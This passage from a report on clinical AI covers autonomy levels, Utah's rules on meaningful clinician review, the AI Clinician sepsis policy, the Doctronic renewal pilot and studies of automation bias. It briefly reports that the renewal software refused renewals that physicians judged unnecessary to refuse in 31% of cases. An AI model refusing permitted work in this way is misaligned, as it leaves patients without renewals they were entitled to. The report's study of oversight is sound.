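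A level belongs to a particular task and action in a particular workflow, so one product can operate at several levels.

One of the two boundaries Liu and Liu single out is between A1 and A2, where the software starts to prepare orders that could be carried out. They require a clinician to give explicit, informed authorisation for that case before the order goes out. A doctor who writes an order herself has to think about the drug and the dose, but she can release a prepared one with a tap, so accepting it takes less effort than questioning it.

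At A3, unlike A2, the action goes ahead without anyone approving that case at the time. The standing order for patients with a readmission risk above 15% is an example. A committee of doctors may have approved the rule, and a nurse gives the dose, but nobody decides whether the individual patient should have it.

A workflow can also drift across the second boundary while the approval button stays on the screen. Utah has drafted a law that tries to prevent this, which Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026), a physician's newsletter, describes. The draft of 24 November defines meaningful review as a licensed clinician's evaluation of the specific output for the specific patient before it reaches her, with the power to change or reject it. Five arrangements do not count:

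- spot checks on some of the outputs;
- checking after the output has reached the patient;
- a sign-off that the software worked or that someone filled in the paperwork;
- a default under which the output takes effect if the clinician does nothing;
- review by someone too overloaded, rushed or poorly informed to judge each output.

The last of these would turn many A2 systems into A3 systems on a busy night. It is also the hardest to enforce, because an inspector would have to know how long a doctor needs for each decision.

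Liu and Liu propose two documents for software that crosses either boundary. One, an automation scope of practice, records what the software may do and under which conditions, much as a hospital records which procedures a nurse may perform. If a hospital wanted software to order a kidney test after discharge, the scope might cover adults who went home with heart failure, allow one test a week, require a recent result on file and send any dangerous potassium level to the doctor on call. Liu and Liu also want controls that withhold, downgrade or suspend an action whenever its supporting conditions fail. In this example, the software would have to stop if its link to the laboratory failed.

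The other document, an autonomy safety case, has to justify that permission with evidence from the place where the software will run, and state the risks that remain. For the kidney test, the hospital would need evidence that the software finds the right patients in the hospital's own records and that someone reads the results. A validation study at another hospital would not be enough.

*Enhancing Physician Resilience to Generative AI* uses the same idea and describes how to define the scope. A hospital splits its workflow into tasks and grades each by clinical risk, urgency, how easy it is to check, and how much it depends on a physician's judgement of context. A task gets stricter review if it could cause severe or irreversible harm, or if the evidence conflicts. The strictest grade contains decisions that nobody may delegate, such as high-stakes treatment choices that are hard to verify.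 Stopping the woman's second diuretic on an untested causal hypothesis would almost certainly belong in that grade.

How much authority a machine can safely have depends on more than how well it performs. *Governing Embodied AI in Clinical Care* (Liu and Liu, 2026), which covers machines that move or operate on patients, would limit a machine's authority by how well people could recover from its failures. The criteria are whether staff can detect a failure, interrupt it, and reverse or compensate for it, and whether the damage has an upper bound. These criteria also work for test and drug orders. An unnecessary blood test meets them easily. An extra dose of diuretic does worse, because staff cannot take it back and the kidney damage may show up only after the patient has gone home.

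Both proposals are conceptual. Liu and Liu say that researchers still have to test whether different people would assign a system the same level, and how much work the documents would create. They treat greater autonomy as optional and accept that A1 or A2 may remain the right level for a task.

### The AI Clinician and learned treatment policies

People can write the rules for an A3 system, but a more ambitious plan is to have a program work out from past records which treatment to give. The best-known attempt is the AI Clinician, which Komorowski, Celi and colleagues described in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis in intensive care* (2018). Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which blood pressure often collapses. Doctors raise it with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels, but disagree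 about how much of each to use.

The researchers used reinforcement learning, a method for learning sequences of decisions from their eventual results:

1. They cut 17,083 intensive-care admissions into four-hour steps. At each step, 48 variables, including blood pressure and laboratory results, described the patient. A clustering program sorted these descriptions into 750 patient states.
2. They divided fluid into five dose levels and vasopressors into five, which gave 25 possible actions.
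3. They set the reward at +100 if the patient was alive after 90 days and −100 if not.
4. From the records, the program estimated how often each action in each state led to each later state, and chose the action with the highest expected reward.

For a step before the final outcome, the value of action a in state s is

Q(s, a) = γ × Σ P(s′ | s, a) × V(s′),

where P(s′ | s, a) is the estimated probability of moving to state s′, V(s′) is the value of the best action available there, and γ, set at 0.99, slightly discounts later rewards. At the final step the calculation is easy to follow. An action after which 80% of patients survive is worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 100 = 60, and one after which 70% survive is worth 40, so the program prefers the first.

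No patient received the resulting doses because of the program, so the researchers had to estimate from past data what would have happened. They gave each past patient a weight,

w = π(a₁ | s₁)/b(a₁ | s₁) × π(a₂ | s₂)/b(a₂ | s₂) × …,

where b is the doctors' estimated probability of choosing the dose they gave and π is the new policy's probability of choosing it. Patients whose doctors happened to act as the policy would have acted get large weights, and the weighted average of their outcomes estimates the policy's value. By this measure the AI Clinician did better than the doctors. In records of 79,073 admissions from other hospitals, mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses matched its recommendations. On average it recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors gave.

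The estimate's main weakness is its weights, which can make it depend on a handful of patients even when the data set is large. If doctors had a 30% chance of matching the policy's choice at each step, independently of the other steps, about 12 patients (0.3⁶ × 17,083) would match throughout the six steps of one day, and probably none would over three days. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) explains how such variance, and the choice of how to summarise a patient's history, can make a policy look better than it is. For example, a four-hour step can hide a collapse in blood pressure that began and ended within it.

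The finding about matching doses is weaker than it sounds, because doctors give the highest doses to the patients most likely to die. A large gap between the given and the recommended dose therefore partly identifies the sickest patients. A policy that recommended no drugs to anyone would show some of the same pattern. Confounding in the records can also bias the estimated effects of the treatments. Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) examined the doses recommended for individual patients and questioned whether the program had learned good treatment at all.

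The developers had taken some precautions. They built 500 versions of the policy and picked one by the lower confidence limit of its estimated value, which reduced the risk of choosing a version that had scored well by chance. They also excluded actions that doctors had rarely taken in a given state. In 2019 they answered critics with a fuller account of the method. In the same year, three of them joined Gottesman and Johansson in writing *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare*, which recommends largely the same questions the critics asked: whether the program had all the information the doctors had, how many patients the evaluation effectively relied on, and whether the policy would behave as intended on new patients.

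Later work has been mixed. Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) defined four hazardous situations in sepsis treatment and found that the AI Clinician recommended fewer hazardous decisions than doctors had made in three of them, with no significant difference in the fourth. When they retrained it with a reward that discouraged such decisions, it was safer by the same test. These results are encouraging, but the test measures agreement with experts' ideas of danger and provides little evidence about survival.

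The CLOVERS trial (2023) bears on the policy's general direction. It randomly assigned 1,563 patients with low blood pressure from sepsis either to less fluid and earlier vasopressors or to more fluid first. By day 90, 14.0% of the first group and 14.9% of the second had died before going home, a difference that chance could easily explain. This makes a large benefit from simply shifting everyone towards vasopressors unlikely, but it does not refute the AI Clinician, because CLOVERS did not test doses tailored to each patient.

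Researchers have since tried narrower questions. In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) had a program learn when to add a second vasopressor to the usual one. The program would have added it in 87% of patients, whereas doctors added it in 31%, and patients whose treatment followed the learned rule had lower odds of dying. This finding also came from past records. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) went further and used a learned policy for insulin doses in 16 hospital patients with diabetes, whose average daily blood sugar fell from 11.1 to 8.6 millimoles per litre. The study can show that the method is workable, but blood sugar often improves in hospital anyway, and without a comparison group the study can't show that the policy caused the fall. None of these studies shows that patients live longer when software chooses the dose.

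### Software that calls a team

The evidence is better for software that decides who needs a clinician's attention. RWJBarnabas Health, an American hospital group, connected a risk score to its rapid-response teams, the clinicians who go to patients who are getting worse. *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams* (Pennic, 2026) describes a study of this system, published in *NEJM AI*, that covered 23,132 patients in 11 hospitals. The score is a modified version of the Epic Deterioration Index. It combines 31 variables from the patient's record, including vital signs, laboratory results and nurses' assessments, and the software recalculates it every 15 minutes. When the score exceeds 60, the software sends an alert straight to the team's phones.

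Among high-risk patients, hospital mortality fell from 23.1% before the rollout to 18.6% after it. The widely quoted 18% is the fall in the odds of death after adjusting for patients' risk, which is easy to mistake for a fall in mortality. At 23.1% mortality, the odds of death are 0.231 / 0.769, or 0.30. Cutting the odds by 18% gives 0.246, which is a risk of 19.8%. The adjusted result amounts to about 3 fewer deaths per 100 high-risk patients.

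That would still be a very large benefit, but the design cannot show that the alerts caused all of it. The rollout took several years, and staffing, treatments and the mix of patients may have changed in ways the adjustment did not capture. The share of high-risk patients whom the team evaluated rose from 25.3% to 37.5%, about 12 more per 100, while transfers to intensive care did not surge. If the extra evaluations alone prevented the 3 deaths, roughly one in four saved a life. That is hard to believe, because fewer than one in four patients in this group died to begin with. Some of the benefit probably came from elsewhere. The team may have sooner reached patients it would have seen anyway, or ward staff may themselves have responded to the alerts.

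The call is arguably an A3 action on Liu and Liu's scale, since no clinician approves it, but the software does not choose a treatment. It needs only an ordinary forecast of which patients are likely to get worse under current care, whereas choosing fluids or vasopressors requires a prediction under intervention. Its mistakes are also easier to recover from. About 80 of every 100 patients with a red score survived their stay, and a team that finds one of them comfortable can leave. If the same score had triggered a litre of fluid, all 100 would have received it, including those whose lungs were already filling with fluid.

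Calling a team carries risks. Visiting a patient who doesn't need help takes the team away from other patients, and ward nurses who come to depend on the alert may stop calling for help when it doesn't go off. A hospital that copies this design should account for both risks.

### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah's pilot of AI prescription renewals comes closer to delegating treatment. State and federal law do not technically allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), but Utah waived its requirements and the FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene. A patient chooses a previously prescribed drug from a list of 191, answers questions and pays $4. The software can then renew the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation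 Agreement* bars the software from starting a drug, changing a treatment plan or handling controlled substances.

The pilot is meant to reduce physician oversight in stages. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) describes a design in which Doctronic's physicians check the first 250 requests in each group of medicines before anything goes to the pharmacy, and the next 1,000 afterwards. The software then works alone unless its own rules require it to call a clinician. Doctronic told Fierce Healthcare that the later stages instead consist of a check of 10% of cases followed by random sampling.

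A clean record over 250 requests would be weak evidence of safety. If the software made a dangerous mistake in 1 renewal in 500, there would be about a 61% chance (0.998²⁵⁰) of seeing none in 250. The chance of seeing none in all 1,250 reviewed requests would be about 8%, but by then 1,000 patients would have received their renewals before anyone checked them.

The pilot has moved more slowly than its publicity suggests. Seven months after the pilot began, Fierce Healthcare reported that it was still in its first phase, in which a physician has to authorise every renewal. That makes it an A2 system at this stage. Nonalgorithmic reports that patients made 2,317 requests from January through September and that the AI completed fewer than 600 of them.

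Doctronic reports 97% agreement with doctors and no adverse events. In the first five months, its software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first physician to review those recommendations agreed 91% of the time. The figure rises to 97% if agreement by either of two physicians counts. Thirteen of the reviewed renewals raised safety concerns on which both physicians disagreed with the AI. The Utah Department of Commerce requires another company, Legion Health, which renews some psychiatric drugs, to reach more than 98% agreement over its first 250 requests and more than 99% over the next 1,000. Doctronic's early results would not have met that requirement at either 91% or 97%.

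The software was also sometimes too cautious. Physicians judged 31% of its refusals unnecessary, and a founder told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the system to approve more. This would probably help some patients, but the earlier reviews would not show how often the tuned system would approve renewals it should refuse.

Agreement between software and doctors is limited evidence because both may lack the same information. The list of drugs includes sacubitril-valsartan, a heart failure treatment that requires blood tests for safe use. If the woman took it and her kidneys had worsened since her last visit, she might answer every question correctly and still receive a dangerous renewal. Researchers writing in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, quoted by Nonalgorithmic, found nothing in public materials to show that the system has access to laboratory results or physicians' notes. "Rules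 cannot escalate on data the system does not see," they write. But Medical Economics (2026) reports that the fee partly pays for retrieving medical records, so the system may have access to some of a patient's history. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considered whether to require access to the patient's ordinary health record.

In April, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter asking the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot immediately. The state kept it running and set up a working group with the board. In slides, the state has since listed several changes, including outside validation of Doctronic's data, better links to health records and the removal of one drug. Ten volunteer clinicians are now reviewing the results. In its update after about three months, the state's AI office said it had no robust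 evidence of benefit because it had scheduled most measurements of benefit for later phases.

Meanwhile the programme has grown. In October Utah signed contracts with University of Utah Health, Intermountain Health and several companies, according to Utah News Dispatch's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026). One new agreement lets an AI system issue first prescriptions for acne, although KLIF's *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?* (2026) notes that doctors must still review every case. In Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, Michelle Mello of Stanford considers most of Doctronic's drugs low-risk but warns that approving one use quickly leads to others.

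Under Utah's draft law, anyone who controls software that acts before a clinician reviews the case would count as a healthcare provider and could face a malpractice claim. A patient could recover the full amount from any one of them. Nonalgorithmic points out that a hospital that configures the software might also count as a controller. The legislature will not consider the draft until its 2027 session. The AMA's position is less absolute than Whyte's warning in January might suggest. Bruce (2026) reports in *AMA* that, under the association's new framework, evidence must justify any clinical authority given to AI.

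### Epic's agents

Epic's plans matter more for a trajectory model because the company makes both Curiosity and the software in which many hospitals write their orders. In October, *Epic explores AI agents for routine visits* (Diaz, 2026) reported that the company was exploring agents to help health systems manage care and reduce delays for appointments. No released Epic product is known to choose a patient's treatment from Curiosity's forecasts. An existing assistant can search a patient's data and fill in sets of orders in advance, according to *Agentic Safety and Guardrails*. If a clinician releases those orders, the assistant works at A2, and removing that approval step would move it to A3.

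A hospital that adopted such agents would do best to decide separately for each action whether software can take it without approval. Software could book the woman's clinic visit, because an unneeded appointment is easy to cancel, and perhaps order her kidney test, if someone is responsible for reading the result. Her doctor, who can examine her first, should keep control of her diuretic dose, at least until a trial shows that patients like her do better when software sets it.

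## How often do clinicians follow wrong outputs?

If the doctor keeps control of the diuretic, the patient's safety depends on what the doctor does when the system is wrong. The formula P₁ = w × (1 − c) used an invented value of 80% for c, the share of errors that clinicians catch. Experiments on wrong advice suggest very different values. In one, inexperienced radiologists misread four in five mammograms after a wrong suggestion. In another, wrong advice caused errors in 0.2% of diagnoses. The results differ partly because the researchers counted different things.

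### How automation bias arises

Checking an output takes effort that accepting it does not. The doctor can check the warning about the painkiller in a minute. To check a 5% readmission risk, she would have to ask about stays in other hospitals, perhaps request the records, and then make her own estimate. The hypothesis about the second diuretic would take a study to check, so she cannot check it on the ward. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer more to an algorithm as its output becomes harder to verify.

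A doctor whose software reliably flags low potassium will look less closely at the potassium column and spend the time on something else. This is usually sensible, but when the software misses a case, the doctor may miss it too.

Clinicians come to trust a system with a good record. If 1 in 100 forecasts is badly wrong and a doctor discharges 20 patients a week, she meets a bad forecast about once every five weeks. If each check takes two minutes, she spends more than three hours checking for every error she finds. She also never hears about some of the errors, so the system's record looks better to her than it is. Relying on a system that is usually right is reasonable, but it is a bias to rely on it just as much when there are signs that it is wrong.

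### Commission, omission, anchoring and ignored advice

An error of commission occurs when the doctor cancels a planned nurse visit after seeing the false 5%. An error of omission occurs when the system shows no warning about the patient's kidneys and the doctor does not look at the tests. Most of the experiments below measure errors of commission, probably because planting a wrong answer is easier than studying the effect of a missing one.

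Over-reliance is a broader term for trusting advice more than its accuracy justifies. It includes cases where the clinician would have been wrong without the advice, so a high rate of agreement with wrong advice does not measure how much harm the advice caused.

Anchoring can be partial. Researchers measure it with the weight of advice,

ω = (F − I) / (A − I),

where I is a person's initial estimate, A is the advice and F is the final estimate. If the doctor thinks the risk is 30%, sees 5% and settles on 17.5%, then ω = (17.5 − 30) / (5 − 30) = 0.5. She has not accepted the 5%, and a study that counted only complete switches would record no error. But if her hospital sends nurses to patients above 20%, this patient loses her visit.

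In *Stuck on Suggestions*, pathologists estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples before and after seeing an AI's estimate. In their final estimates, they gave the AI's figure a weight of 0.44 and their own earlier figure 0.55. Under a ten-second countdown, the weights were 0.48 and 0.50. Giving good independent advice about half the weight is rational. But the pathologists also moved towards the AI's figure when it was inaccurate, less strongly than when it was accurate.

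Clinicians can also ignore good advice. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, found over-reliance or related biases in 10 of them. It also describes clinicians who dismissed alerts, and clinicians whose trust collapsed after they saw a system make a mistake, even though its performance was still within the expected range. A safeguard that makes clinicians doubt every output would lead them to follow fewer wrong outputs but reject more correct ones, so a useful study has to count both kinds of error.

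### Experiments with wrong advice

Concern about people following wrong software advice predates modern AI. Ethical Psychology (2026) summarises a systematic review of 74 studies from healthcare, aviation and other fields. In that review, wrong advice from decision-support software raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26% in relative terms. If clinicians alone were wrong in 20% of cases, they would be wrong in about 25% with the wrong advice.

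Such averages can hide large differences between people. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (Roy, Rashid and Mia, 2026) describes a study by Povyakalo and colleagues of software that marked suspicious areas on mammograms. With the software, the share of cancers found rose by 1.6 percentage points among the least discriminating readers but fell by 14.5 points among the six most discriminating.

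*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes the best-known experiment with planted errors. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

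| Radiologists | Correct ratings with a correct suggestion | Correct ratings with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These effects are very large, and experience reduced but did not eliminate them. But the radiologists were rating images in a study and were not responsible for patients. After a few weeks, they would probably stop trusting a product that was wrong in 30% of cases.

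The software's explanations do not reliably help clinicians avoid following wrong outputs. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, clinicians' accuracy in Jabbour and colleagues' study of biased AI advice fell to 61.7% when they saw only the biased predictions and to 63.9% when they also saw the model's explanations, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers concluded that clinicians may not be able to act as a failsafe against flawed AI.

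Clinicians trained to use AI still follow some wrong outputs. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial by Qazi and colleagues of 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course that included critical evaluation of AI output. They had 75 minutes for six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Half of the physicians received error-free recommendations. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

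Physicians given error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those given partly wrong advice. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with partly wrong advice.

The average gap of 11.6 points understates the effect of a wrong recommendation, because only three of the six cases contained one. If both groups did equally well on the other three, scores on the cases with wrong recommendations would have been about 23 points lower.

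The comparison also overstates the harm of having the software, because the control group had correct advice instead of no advice. Physicians scored 85% with correct advice and 62% with wrong advice, a difference of 23 points. If they would have scored 75% on the flawed cases working alone, 13 of those points would be harm compared with having no software, and the other 10 would be a benefit they missed. A hospital deciding whether to buy the system needs to know the harm compared with having no software, which cannot be calculated from this trial.

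The physicians in this trial had more than 12 minutes per case. The FDA mainly worries about automation bias in urgent decisions, but the trial suggests that doctors can also follow wrong advice when they have plenty of time.

### Does experience protect clinicians?

In most of these studies, more experienced clinicians relied less on the software. *Stuck on Suggestions* found this among pathologists. *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* tested how well students and physicians diagnosed ear infections when given made-up AI advice. It used an index of automation bias on which values above 1 mean that the AI misleads people towards the wrong diagnosis. The index fell from 1.4 among medical students to 0.9 among physicians with at least 11 years of experience.

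But seniority does not reliably protect doctors from following wrong outputs. In Povyakalo and colleagues' study, the best readers' performance fell the most. A review of 45 studies found inconsistent results on who benefits from AI support, according to Vanderbilt University's *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence assisted decision making in medicine* (2026). A hospital should not assume that its senior doctors will catch the errors its junior doctors miss.

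Distrust doesn't fully protect clinicians from following wrong recommendations. *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* reports a small experiment, mostly with nurses, in which participants trusted wrong recommendations less than correct ones on average but still accepted half of the wrong ones. The paper contrasts this with a study by Küper and colleagues, in which 223 dermatologists mostly relied on their own judgement rather than the AI's advice. They were classifying images in their own specialty, so they had good reason to trust themselves.

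### Why some studies find so little harm

The lowest figure comes from *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). Eight pathologists each diagnosed 658 cases from tissue slides twice, at least four weeks apart, once with predictions from the PulmoFoundation model and once without. Their accuracy was 91.7% with the model and 83.2% without it. In 12 of the 5,264 assisted readings (0.2%), a pathologist adopted a wrong diagnosis from the model despite diagnosing the case correctly without it.

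This figure is low mainly because the model was rarely wrong. It displayed a wrong diagnosis in 120 readings, and in 93 of these the pathologist gave the same diagnosis. In 81 of the 93, the pathologist had also been wrong without the model, so those 81 matches are weak evidence that the model caused the errors.

When the model was wrong, pathologists who had been right on their own gave up the correct diagnosis at least 31% of the time. Pathologists reached the correct diagnosis in 26 of the 120 readings. Adding the 12 harmful switches, in which they gave up a correct diagnosis, and the one remaining reading gives at most 39 readings in which they could have been right on their own, and 12 of 39 is 31%.

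The 35% from Chanda and colleagues' experiment on skin disease is the same kind of figure.

| Study | Correct answers given up when the AI was wrong, out of all assisted decisions | The same, out of cases where the clinician was right alone and the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | 12 of 5,264 (0.2%) | 12 of at most 39 (31% or more) |
| Chanda and colleagues | 17 of 736 (2.3%) | 17 of 48 (35%) |

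The rates in the middle column differ by a factor of ten, but those in the last column are similar. The 7% from *Stuck on Suggestions* belongs in the middle column. It is a share of all assisted estimates, including those where the AI was right, so the rate among wrong suggestions must be higher. The pathologists in that study switched to the AI's side of a clinical cut-off 67 times, and 38 of those switches were harmful, even though their estimates became more accurate on average.

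The last column matters for the risk assessment because w already accounts for how often the software is wrong. The two studies suggest a c of 65% to 69% at best. With c at 65% and w still at 1 in 100, the hospital group that expected four serious injuries a year would expect seven. This estimate is rough because both denominators are small, and Guo and colleagues' pathologists might have changed some diagnoses on a second reading anyway. Chanda and colleagues' physicians also recorded their own answer first, which busy doctors may not do.

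There are real differences between the studies in what clinicians could check and how often the advice was wrong. A pathologist can re-examine the evidence, but a ward doctor cannot see the events that a forecast left out. The share of wrong advice ranged from 2% in Guo and colleagues' trial to half of the cases in Qazi and colleagues' treatment group. People who see many errors may become suspicious, and people who see very few may stop checking, so neither extreme shows how doctors would treat a system that is wrong once in 100 cases.

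Open-ended plans may also leave clinicians more room for judgement than a single diagnosis does. In *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026), nine primary care physicians revised their plans after reading an AI's suggestions. They made very few harmful changes and often used only some of the suggestions. Physicians have to choose which tests are worth doing, whereas an AI can list every possible one.

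In Guo and colleagues' trial, pathologists made more errors when they ignored the model's correct advice than when its advice was wrong. They made more than 400 wrong diagnoses while using the model, and the model had displayed the correct diagnosis in more than 300 of these cases.

### Advice about treatment

The system's causal hypotheses concern treatment, where the correct answer is harder for an expert to recognise than it is in diagnosis. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) ran the closest experiment, reported in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*. Their model compares a patient with similar past patients, estimates the risk of death under twelve combinations of fluid and vasopressor treatment, and recommends the one with the lowest risk. A developer could produce hypotheses about the diuretic in much the same way.

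In the records of 6,928 patients, the model's recommendations looked better overall than the doctors' decisions. The advantage disappeared in complex cases, such as those with abnormal results in several organ systems. The researchers therefore wrote six complex cases and gave them to 228 American critical care physicians. Each physician saw one kind of advice and also decided one case without advice. Five sepsis experts had rated every possible treatment beforehand.

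| Advice shown | Optimal choices | Optimal choices if physicians had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

The physicians clearly did not just follow the model's advice. When shown a single recommendation, they chose far better than the model did, often by picking a treatment one step away from a poor suggestion. Some wrote that the advice had made them think harder about the patient. None of the three displays produced significantly different results from no advice, so the experiment does not show that the model helped. But it is good evidence that bad treatment advice does not always make decisions worse.

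Physicians chose the exact treatment that the model recommended in 26.8% of decisions, compared with 8.0% when they had no advice, and the increase was about as large for poor recommendations as for good ones. When the list of options to avoid wrongly included a good treatment, the share of physicians choosing a listed treatment fell from 15.5% to 4.1%. A hypothesis such as "Stopping the second diuretic would lower her chance of readmission" in effect lists the diuretic as an option to avoid. These physicians were specialists in a disease they treat regularly, and a junior doctor might not know enough to improve on a bad suggestion.

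Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested whether doctors would notice from their own results that a causal claim was false. They analysed the answers of 105 physicians who treated 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified half the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as barely sensitive. In fact, the drug worked equally well in both groups, where 70% of patients recovered with it and 20% without it. The physicians saw the outcome after each decision.

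The physicians gave the drug to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. At the end, they rated its effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second, although the correct rating was 50 for both. In another experiment, the drug had no effect on any patient, and the physicians failed to realise this.

The false label helped create the evidence that seemed to confirm it. On average, recoveries in the first group would be

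0.89 × 70% + 0.11 × 20% ≈ 65%,

and in the second

0.56 × 70% + 0.44 × 20% = 48%.

A physician who remembered only how many patients recovered would conclude that the AI had been right. To find the error, she would have to compare treated with untreated patients within each group, but she had left only about three of the 30 patients in the first group untreated.

The task was artificial. The physicians had no clinical information except the label, so following it at first was reasonable. But most of them did not correct the mistake even with immediate feedback on 60 similar patients, which ward doctors almost never get. A doctor who stops a second diuretic in three patients a year is much less likely to discover that the hypothesis was wrong.

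### The Kenyan trial

Experiments with written cases cannot show what happens to patients. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) followed patients in a large trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, published in *Nature Medicine*. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers in 16 clinics in and around Nairobi to work with or without a tool called AI Consult. Clinical officers have a three-year diploma and provide much of Kenya's primary care. The tool used GPT-4o, now an old model, to read what the officers typed into the record and offer unprompted advice, which they were free to ignore.

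The trial enrolled 9,691 patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose officers had the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose officers did not. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The researchers estimate the effect at between 13 fewer failures and 1 more per 1,000 patients, so the tool is unlikely to reduce or increase failures by much.

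Experts who reviewed the records of 2,000 visits were more likely to judge the diagnosis and the treatment plan appropriate when the officer had the tool, with odds ratios of 1.74 and 1.71. But the trial found no clear difference in correct antibiotic use or in treatment for high blood pressure. The better written plans may not have changed the care patients received, and most patients in primary care recover whatever the officer does.

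The main problem in this trial was that officers ignored advice. The tool raised a red alert when it classified an officer's entry as wrong or harmful. Experts reviewed 1,000 of these alerts. They rated the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 918 and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 42. Officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The experts considered the officer's response justified in only 284.

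The reviewers found no serious harm caused by the tool. This supports using such a tool in similar clinics, but it is weak evidence about automation bias, because officers rarely received bad advice. It is also weak evidence about rare injuries, because 33 patients died or went into hospital, too few to detect a modest difference. The researchers mention simulations suggesting that detecting one would take more than 100,000 patients.

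### Loss of skill

A clinician can catch an error only if she could have made the judgement herself. If years of reading forecasts make clinicians worse at estimating risk, they will catch fewer errors and c will fall, even if they remain alert.

The best evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which software marks possible polyps on the video. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports on an observational study in Poland (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) in which doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of unassisted colonoscopies before clinics introduced AI and 22.4% afterwards. Other changes over the same period, such as a different mix of patients, could explain some of the drop.

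*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a study planned in advance. Thirteen Norwegian endoscopists performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before, during and after using the software. The table shows how often the endoscopists found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

| Endoscopists | Before | With AI | After |
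|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's performance differed significantly before and after using the software. For the experienced doctors, the odds ratio was 0.93 (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The fall in Poland corresponds to an odds ratio of about 0.73, just outside that range, so the Norwegian results are evidence against a loss that large but don't rule out a smaller one. The inexperienced group's result is harder to interpret because trainees normally improve with practice, which could have hidden a loss from using the software.

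Pedersen and colleagues' trial is the stronger of the two studies, and fears of rapid, severe loss of skill now look exaggerated, at least for colonoscopy. However, estimating a patient's prognosis is a different skill from colonoscopy, which is visual. Ten of the 13 endoscopists also did no more than 107 examinations with the software, while a hospital might use a trajectory model for a decade.

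### What is missing for forecasts and hypotheses

None of these experiments used a trajectory prediction. Something on the slide or in the case description usually contradicts a wrong diagnosis, but there may be no such evidence against a wrong probability. If the system gives the woman with heart failure a 5% chance of readmission and she is readmitted, the forecast could still have been correct, since one in 20 patients with a correct 5% forecast is readmitted.

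Doctors will learn slowly from experience which forecasts are wrong. Suppose a doctor sees ten patients whose forecast risk of returning to hospital is 5% but whose true risk is 30%. There is about a 15% chance that at most one of them returns, which would seem consistent with the forecast. In practice, the ten would be scattered among hundreds of patients with correct forecasts, and some would return to a different hospital. Feedback on causal hypotheses is even weaker, because a doctor who stops a drug never sees what would have happened if the patient had kept taking it.

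Nor has anyone in these studies measured how often clinicians read a correct forecast under current care as permission to do less.

A convincing study would need two parts. In the first, ward doctors would plan discharges for realistic simulated patients while handling interruptions and a full workload. Researchers would randomly assign them to no system, a system with correct outputs, or one with occasional planted errors. Including a group with no system would show whether errors do harm or only reduce the system's benefit, which Qazi and colleagues' trial could not show. The errors should include a forecast from an incomplete record, a hypothesis that rests on confounding, and a missing warning, to test whether doctors overlook problems the system fails to flag. Researchers would count cancelled visits and stopped drugs rather than score the doctors' reasoning.

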